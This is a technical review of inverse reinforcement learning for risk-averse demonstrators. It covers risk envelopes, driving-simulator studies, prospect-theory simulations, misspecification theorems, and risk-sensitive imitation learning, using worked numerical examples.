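A learner that can influence the demonstrator's surroundings should do so deliberately, since the right change in circumstances can be more informative than many repeated observations. Chen and colleagues' method chooses disturbances in this way to learn the risk envelope. Each disturbance affects the state in which the demonstrator acts next, and therefore the direction of the learner's next cut.

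To find the direction of a cut, the learner lists what the observed action would cost under each possible disturbance and subtracts the average. Costs of 1, 2 and 6 give the direction (−2, −1, 3). For every disturbance it could cause, the learner then simulates the next state. It doesn't know what the demonstrator will do there, so it tries random actions and computes the directions of the resulting cuts. It compares them with the directions of earlier cuts that removed something, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The probability of causing a disturbance is proportional to

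exp(−total similarity to earlier useful cuts)

Suppose there has been one useful cut, with the costs above. A disturbance that leads to costs of 2, 3 and 7 would repeat its direction exactly. One that leads to costs of 6, 2 and 1 has a similarity of −0.79 to it. If these are the only options, the learner picks the repeat 14% of the time and the new direction 86% of the time.

Learning was faster in Chen and colleagues' simulations. In one run, a disturbance chosen at the seventh step led to a cut in a region that the original method, in another run, had not explored after 47 steps. The rule is only a heuristic, however, because an earlier cut may have been loose. Another cut in the same direction would then be useful, but the learner can't tell whether the earlier cut was loose without knowing the envelope.

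The evidence from people is much weaker. Every four seconds, the leading car in the driving simulator kept its speed, accelerated or braked, with probabilities that stayed fixed throughout. People change their driving style between sessions, which would have made a comparison unreliable, so Chen and colleagues did not let the learner choose the manoeuvres. They checked afterwards whether the rule would have given higher probabilities to the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. At the most informative moment, it would have given acceleration a probability of 42%, only slightly above the existing probability of about 40%.

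Active choice could also change what the learner is trying to measure. If the leading car brakes more often to test the driver's reaction, the driver may come to expect braking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt and that their method assumes a fixed envelope. The method also needs the cost function first, so it can help to find α once K is known but cannot separate the two. The questions designed by Cheng and colleagues can separate them if the true combination is on the learner's list.

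### What each method has to assume

All the methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming part of the answer. In the table, "guarantee" means a proof about what the method recovers.

| Method | Learned | Fixed in advance | Guarantee | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Parameters of the value function | Reward, formula, reference point | Correct gradients, but possibly a local optimum | No |
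| Singh and colleagues, one decision, known cost | Risk envelope | Cost function | Exact predictions in the limit, for convex costs and no mistakes | No |
| Singh and colleagues, one decision, unknown cost | Envelope and cost weights | Cost features | None for the separate estimates | No |
| Singh and colleagues, several decisions | Envelope and cost weights | Cost features, directions of the faces, form of noise | None | Ten people in a driving simulator |
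| Lazzati and Metelli | Utility function | Reward | A utility function that nearly fits | 15 people, hypothetical choices |
| Cheng and colleagues | Cost, spectral risk measure, discount factor | List of candidates | The true candidate in the limit, if the learner designs the environments | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Distribution of rewards | Risk measure | Convergence, for a nested measure | No |
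| Sun and colleagues | Utility weights, then curvature and probability weighting | Beliefs about other drivers, reference point | None | Recorded drivers |
| Shah and colleagues | Planner and rewards | Same planner in all tasks, plus some known rewards or near-optimal behaviour | None | No |

Only Cheng and colleagues have a guarantee for recovering reward and risk attitude together, and they tested their method only in simulations. The joint estimates from real behaviour have no such guarantee, so a good fit to the drivers' behaviour in these studies can't establish that the estimates separate reward from risk attitude correctly.

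Research on identification has advanced further for demonstrators who maximise expected reward. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often assume that the reward for one action, called the anchor, is known in every state. In a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, Lee and colleagues used the option to stop reading as the anchor and set its reward to zero. The policy then determines the other rewards, if the discount factor and the beliefs are known.

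The detour serves as the anchor in the road example, and an error in its assumed value would distort both the inferred reward and the inferred risk attitude. Suppose the cautious driver enjoys the scenery on the detour as much as a saving of 10, and the learner doesn't know this. At p = 1 the driver is indifferent when the detour costs 54, so the learner infers that K is 50 instead of 40. At p = 0.1 the driver is indifferent at 30, so the learner infers that K/α is 260 instead of 160. The inferred level α is then 0.19 instead of 0.25, and the learner overstates both the driver's dislike of damage and their caution.

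Some predictions don't require the learner to separate reward from risk attitude. Rawat and Rust cite recent work showing that certain predictions for new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data. In the road example, all drivers with K/α = 160 and α of at least 0.25 make the same choices wherever the chance of damage is at most 25%, even if the price of the detour changes. A planner can therefore use either explanation to predict how drivers will respond to a new toll on such roads, but needs the right one to estimate how much they would gain from better repair insurance.

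## How badly does a risk-neutral model misread a risk-averse demonstrator?

A risk-neutral learner may mispredict what the demonstrator does next, infer the wrong reward, or cause harm by acting on that reward in a new setting. These errors don't always occur together. In the road example, the learner overestimated the cost of damage fourfold and still predicted every choice on roads with at most a 25% chance of damage. But if damage were certain, it would accept a cost of up to 164 to avoid a road that the driver assesses at 44.

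### Ten people behind an erratic driver

The best evidence on prediction comes from Singh and colleagues, who put ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants were asked to follow another car as closely as possible without passing or hitting it. The leading car made a random manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, with a 30% chance of braking each time. Participants knew the four manoeuvres, their timing, and that the leading car would not react to their driving, but they did not know the probabilities.

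Each participant practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute of training data and another minute of test data. Singh and colleagues then compared two learners. The risk-sensitive one used their multi-step algorithm, which fits a risk envelope along with the cost weights. The risk-neutral one used the same six cost features, kind of Boltzmann noise and planning horizon, but modelled drivers as minimising expected cost under the true probabilities.

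For each 1.5-second segment of the test, a learner assigns a probability to each of 15 possible trajectories. The prediction error is the average distance between these trajectories and the one the participant drove. The table shows how much the risk-sensitive learner reduced this error.

| Participant | Following distance | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 16.3% |
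| 6 | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 3.3% | −2.7% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12.0% |

The error in following distance fell for every participant, by 10.6% on average. The error in relative speed fell by 11.4% on average but rose slightly for one participant.

Participant 2, the most cautious driver Singh and colleagues describe in detail, stayed about six car lengths behind on average. When the gap shrank to less than four car lengths at one point, the risk-sensitive learner correctly predicted with 89% probability that this driver would brake. The risk-neutral learner spread its probability over many trajectories, including some that would have brought the cars even closer together. Participant 4, whom Singh and colleagues classify as risk-neutral, stayed about three car lengths behind, and the two learners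 predicted this driver's following distance almost equally well.

The risk-neutral learner did clearly better in four segments of participant 2's test drive. In two of them, the risk-sensitive learner predicted braking about 1.5 seconds too early. In the other two, it underestimated how strongly the driver would accelerate or brake. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting of the risk envelope and point out that the cars were five or six lengths apart each time, so a wrong prediction mattered little for safety.

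### Caution, mistaken beliefs or a more flexible model?

The comparison doesn't isolate risk aversion, because the risk-neutral learner used probabilities that the participants had never seen. A driver who minimises expected cost but overestimates the chance of braking would also follow at a greater distance. Only the risk-sensitive learner has an envelope that can represent this belief.

The fitted envelopes suggest that drivers' beliefs about the odds influenced their behavior. Participant 2's envelope covers braking probabilities from about 0.5 to 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3. The envelope of a driver who knew the odds and used CVaR would include 0.3. Participant 5's envelope also excludes the true value, but it contains only very low probabilities of braking.

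Chance alone probably doesn't explain participant 2's envelope. The leading car made about 40 random manoeuvres in a minute, so the observed share of braking would typically lie within about 7 percentage points of 30%. A driver who counted the manoeuvres would rarely estimate 50%, but one who remembers near-collisions better than uneventful moments might. The lower limit of a fitted envelope is also often uncertain.

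Participant 5's behaviour is harder to interpret. The envelope allows a wide range of probabilities for acceleration, and Singh and colleagues say that this uncertainty led the driver to brake early to keep a safe distance. But a driver who mainly worries that the leading car will speed away has a reason to stay close.

The sideways predictions also suggest that extra flexibility accounts for some of the improvement. Singh and colleagues describe the two learners as comparable here, because the errors were only 0.19 to 0.42 metres and most of the risk came from acceleration and braking. But the average improvement was 11.0%, about the same as for following distance. Even for the driver they classify as risk-neutral, predictions improved by 12.0%.

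Testing on a separate minute of driving prevents a learner from benefiting simply by memorising the training data. But all ten participants faced the same sequence of manoeuvres in the test, so any peculiarity of that sequence affected all the results. It would also be useful to compare the risk-sensitive learner with a risk-neutral one that estimates each driver's beliefs about the probabilities. If the risk-neutral learner predicted equally well, the study would provide no evidence of risk aversion.

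### What happens to the inferred reward?

Prediction errors can understate how badly a learner misreads someone, because the learner adjusts the reward to fit the behaviour. Singh and colleagues report the main cost weights for two of the drivers:

| Cost feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
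| Being closer than 2.5 m | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Being further away than 2.5 m | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Abrupt changes in acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

For participant 5, the risk-neutral learner puts 2.5 times as much weight on being too close and only about a third as much on being too far away, so the ratio between the two weights changes by a factor of seven. A robot using the risk-neutral weights would treat this person as caring much more about keeping clear of other cars.

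For participant 2, most of the weights hardly changed, even though predictions improved more. Singh and colleagues argue from this that adjusting the cost weights cannot replace a model of risk. The weight on being too close did fall by half, whereas the risk-neutral learner in the road example exaggerates the cost of damage. This weight may be hard to estimate because the penalty applies only when the cars are almost touching, and this driver stayed far behind.

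Nobody knows these drivers' true cost weights, so the study can show that the two learners disagree but not which one is right. Simulated demonstrators avoid this problem. Tung and colleagues (July 2026) simulated a robot that moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. They trained their learners on choices between pairs of robot actions instead of demonstrations. For every scene and action, 50 simulated runs gave a distribution over five features, including the robot's progress and the number of collisions.

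The simulated users, called teachers, all have the same reward weights but differ in how they treat chance. One maximises expected reward. The others follow cumulative prospect theory, either with the laboratory values or with stronger loss aversion and probability distortion. All choose between actions A and B with the probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V(A) − V(B))))

where V is the teacher's own valuation. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options. One learner assumes that teachers maximise expected reward, and the other fits the parameters of prospect theory along with the reward weights.

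Tung and colleagues measure regret, which is how much worse the learner's chosen action is than the teacher's in scenes outside the training data. They report it as learning curves over five runs and give no numerical values in the text. Each learner had the lower regret with the kind of teacher it assumed. With both prospect-theory teachers, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-reward learner's regret remained higher. With the risk-neutral teacher, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters were a disadvantage.

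Suppose one run in 50 ends in a collision and the teacher counts only that run as a loss. With the laboratory values, the weighting formula turns the 2% chance into 7.7%, and loss aversion multiplies the harm by 2.25. If we ignore the slight curvature of the value function, the teacher weighs the collision at 8.7 times its expected harm. The factor is 3.8 at a 10% chance of collision and 2.25 when collision is certain. No single collision penalty can reproduce the teacher's choices at all three probabilities, so a learner that fits the penalty to rare collisions will exaggerate the harm of frequent ones.

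Tung and colleagues conclude that the matching learner can separate reward weights from risk attitude. Regret is only indirect evidence for this, because a learner can choose good actions with the wrong combination of weights and risk parameters. Comparing the inferred weights with the true ones, which are known in this simulation, would test it more directly. The matching learner also had the correct formula for its teachers, which it would not have with real people.

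### When is a wrong behavioural model harmless?

Simulations cover only selected cases. Skalse and Abate instead ask which mismatches between learner and demonstrator can never lead to a wrong reward. Suppose the demonstrator has reward R and follows behavioural model g, but the learner assumes model f. The learner observes the policy g(R) and finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R).

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call f robust to g if R′ is always equivalent to R. "Equivalent" can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that the learner would succeed if f were correct, and that g never produces a policy that f rules out. They prove:

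- A learner that assumes error-free optimal behaviour is not robust to any other behavioural model.
- A Boltzmann learner recovers the ranking of all policies only if the demonstrator also follows a Boltzmann policy, though β may be wrong.
- The same holds for maximum causal entropy and the weight of its bonus for randomness.
- None of these learners is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial environments.

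This definition does not distinguish a tiny error in the reward from a huge one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between rewards. For each reward, it takes the smallest version that potential shaping and redistribution can produce and scales it to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between these scaled versions. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if the scaled versions point in opposite directions. A model f is ε-robust to g if R′ always lies within ε of R and the conditions from the earlier definition hold, with exact equivalence relaxed to a distance of at most ε.

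The results are still mostly negative. For any learner with a continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann learner, no limit on the change in the demonstrator's policy guarantees a reward distance below the maximum of 1. Suppose one driver values the main road 0.01 more than a shortcut, and another values the shortcut 0.01 more. With β = 1, they take the main road on 50.25% and 49.75% of trips. Their policies are almost the same, but their rewards are at the maximum distance because the measure ignores scale. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because confusing the two drivers would lower each driver's reward by only 0.01 per trip.

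A mistake about probabilities can cause a much larger error in the inferred reward. Suppose a trip has a 10% chance of ending in a traffic jam, but the driver believes the chance is 11%. Arriving is worth 1,000 to the driver and the jam is worth −8,091. Given this belief, the two outcomes cancel out, so the driver is indifferent between going and staying at home. A learner that assumes the driver knows the true odds concludes that the trip is worth nothing, but it is actually worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 8,091 = 91. Skalse and Abate prove that no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however small the mistake about the probabilities. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards, where 90 degrees would mean they were unrelated.

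These guarantees cover every possible reward, including ones with large values that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might allow stronger guarantees, as long as the set still contains the true reward.

### Which of these results apply to risk attitudes?

Risk attitudes don't appear in any of the theorems. The theorem on transition probabilities applies to a risk-neutral demonstrator with mistaken beliefs, such as the pessimistic driver from the previous section. It doesn't directly cover a demonstrator with a risk envelope, because that demonstrator's worst-case odds depend on the reward. In their longer article, Skalse and Abate list risk sensitivity as a known form of misspecification and cite Singh and colleagues' work as an attempt to reduce that misspecification.

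Their general condition does cover risk attitudes. A Boltzmann learner is ε-robust to a demonstrator only if they behave like a Boltzmann demonstrator whose reward is within ε of the true one. If the cautious driver from the road example makes Boltzmann choices based on the assessed costs, the learner infers a damage cost of 160 instead of 40. The guarantee therefore depends on how far apart the rewards with these two damage costs are.

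The true and inferred rewards can rank routes differently. With a 20% chance of damage, the road has an expected cost of 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 under the true reward and 4 + 0.2 × 160 = 36 under the inferred one. A detour with a cost of 20 is therefore worse than the road under the true reward but better under the inferred one.

But the driver also prefers the detour, because they value the road at 36. So unless the driver's caution is a mistake, a navigation system that maximises expected reward would serve them better with the wrong reward than with the right one. Skalse and Abate's measure of error doesn't capture this, because it compares only how the rewards rank expected returns.

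### Allowing for a bounded loss

A learner can also avoid a detailed behavioural model by setting a limit on how much expected return the demonstrator gives up. Kim and colleagues (May 2026) keep every reward under which the demonstrator's expected return is at most ε below the best possible. With several demonstrators, they keep only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit.

Kim and colleagues developed the method for demonstrators with limited skill, but it can also accommodate caution. In the coin-flip example, the prize is worth three times the sure payment, but a risk-neutral learner that allows for no error excludes this value. If we scale the two rewards to sum to 1, the sure payment is worth 0.25 and the prize 0.75. The flip is then worth 0.375 on average, so the demonstrator gives up 0.125 by taking the sure payment. With ε = 0.125, the learner allows any prize worth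 up to three times the sure payment, which includes the true value.

The learner has to know ε in advance. A value that is too small excludes the true reward, and one that is too large leaves many wrong rewards. The method also doesn't identify the demonstrator's risk attitude. Its advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a single explanation of the data. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which demonstrators provide enough information to recover the right set of rewards almost exactly, but a maximum-entropy or ranking-based learner still infers a reward that is wrong by a fixed amount.

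### Can a biased demonstrator reveal more?

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan use simulated demonstrators in 20 random 10-state MDPs to measure how much a known bias helps the learner. The learner must identify the true reward among 64 candidates. Its score is the average of −log P, where P is the probability it finally assigns to the true reward. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all candidates scores log 64 = 4.16.

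In simulations of eight kinds of bias, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness and distorted beliefs, seven led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour for at least one strength of the bias, when the learner knew the exact bias. Boltzmann noise shows how this can happen. If one road has a reward of −10 and another has −12, a rational driver always takes the first, and would do the same if the second had −20. With β = 0.1, a Boltzmann driver takes the worse road on 45% of trips when its reward is −12 and 27% when it is −20, so the learner can infer how much worse it is.

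Optimism or pessimism is the bias that most resembles a risk attitude. The demonstrator multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With ω = −0.0046, the demonstrator treats an even chance of 150 or nothing as a one-in-three chance of winning 150, and so values the coin flip at 50. Optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best inference of all with 30-step trajectories, so this result is evidence about risk-seeking rather than caution.

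The bias based on prospect theory was the only one that never improved inference. A demonstrator with this bias replaces each gain r with log(1 + r) and each loss with a multiple of −log(1 + |r|), then maximises the expected total. This changes how much they value each reward, but not how they weight probabilities. The logarithm also shrinks the differences between large rewards, which probably makes those rewards harder to tell apart.

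Chan, Critch and Dragan also test what happens when the learner assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 10 but the demonstrator has a different bias. The inference could be worse than no inference, because the learner assigned high probability to the wrong reward. Knowing the type of bias, but not its strength, was often enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann noise. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems because they concern average performance in random environments rather than the worst possible reward.

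In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, inferring the reward from demonstrators who planned three steps ahead gave a score of 0.690, compared with 1.383 for those who planned seven steps ahead. Lower is better, and guessing scores 1.386. The short-sighted drivers sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, while the others drove in much the same way whatever their reward. This result concerns short-sightedness, and the researchers did not test whether real people's caution is equally informative.

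### When is copying enough?

The learner doesn't need the right reward if it only has to behave like the demonstrator in the same environment. It can copy the demonstrator's actions directly (behaviour cloning) or match the overall pattern of behaviour. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016, matches the overall pattern by training a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The learner changes its policy until the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

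Early work on risk-sensitive imitation found that policies learned by GAIL had worse tail outcomes than they should. *RAIL* (2017) treats the classifier's output as a cost and adds the CVaR of the total cost to the objective. This makes the learner more cautious but doesn't estimate how cautious the demonstrator is. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), Lacotte and colleagues aim for a learner that does at least as well as the demonstrator on a weighted combination of average cost and CVaR, which they point out risk-neutral imitation can't guarantee.

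For example, suppose a coin flip pays 100 or nothing, and the demonstrator then chooses between a sure 50 and another flip for 100 or nothing. The demonstrator gambles after winning and takes the sure 50 after losing. A copy that ignores past reward picks each option half the time, because that is how often the demonstrator picks it. Both average a total of 100, but the demonstrator always ends up with at least 50, while the copy ends up with nothing one time in eight. The average over the worst quarter of cases is 50 for the demonstrator and 25 for the copy.

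In their 2025 work on imitation, Lazzati and Metelli criticise both risk-sensitive methods because they produce only policies that ignore past reward and match only a small part of the return distribution. Their own version of behaviour cloning adds the total reward so far to the state. They tested it on 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the learner's and demonstrator's return distributions.

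| Demonstrator's choices depend on | Method | 20 trajectories | 300 trajectories | 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Ordinary cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| History | Cloning with running total | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Current state and step only | Ordinary cloning | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Current state and step only | Cloning with running total | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

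Ordinary cloning is enough for a demonstrator whose choices depend only on the current situation, even a very risk-averse one, and it doesn't require the reward. A demonstrator who applies a nested risk measure usually chooses this way. If the demonstrator applies static CVaR or a curved utility function to the total reward, ordinary cloning can remain wrong however much data it gets.

Cloning also needs demonstrations of most situations the learner will face. With 300 states and five actions, the error of both kinds of cloning stayed at about 0.17 as the number of trajectories rose from 20 to 10,000. Lazzati and Metelli's other algorithm uses known transition probabilities to search for a policy with the right distribution of returns. It only has to estimate that distribution from the demonstrations, and the estimate's error fell from 0.169 to 0.008. The resulting policy's error is at most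 about twice the estimate's error if the running totals are precise enough. In the small environments, rounding rewards to multiples of 0.5 instead of 0.05 raised this algorithm's error with 10,000 trajectories from 0.011 to 0.106, which is worse than ordinary cloning.
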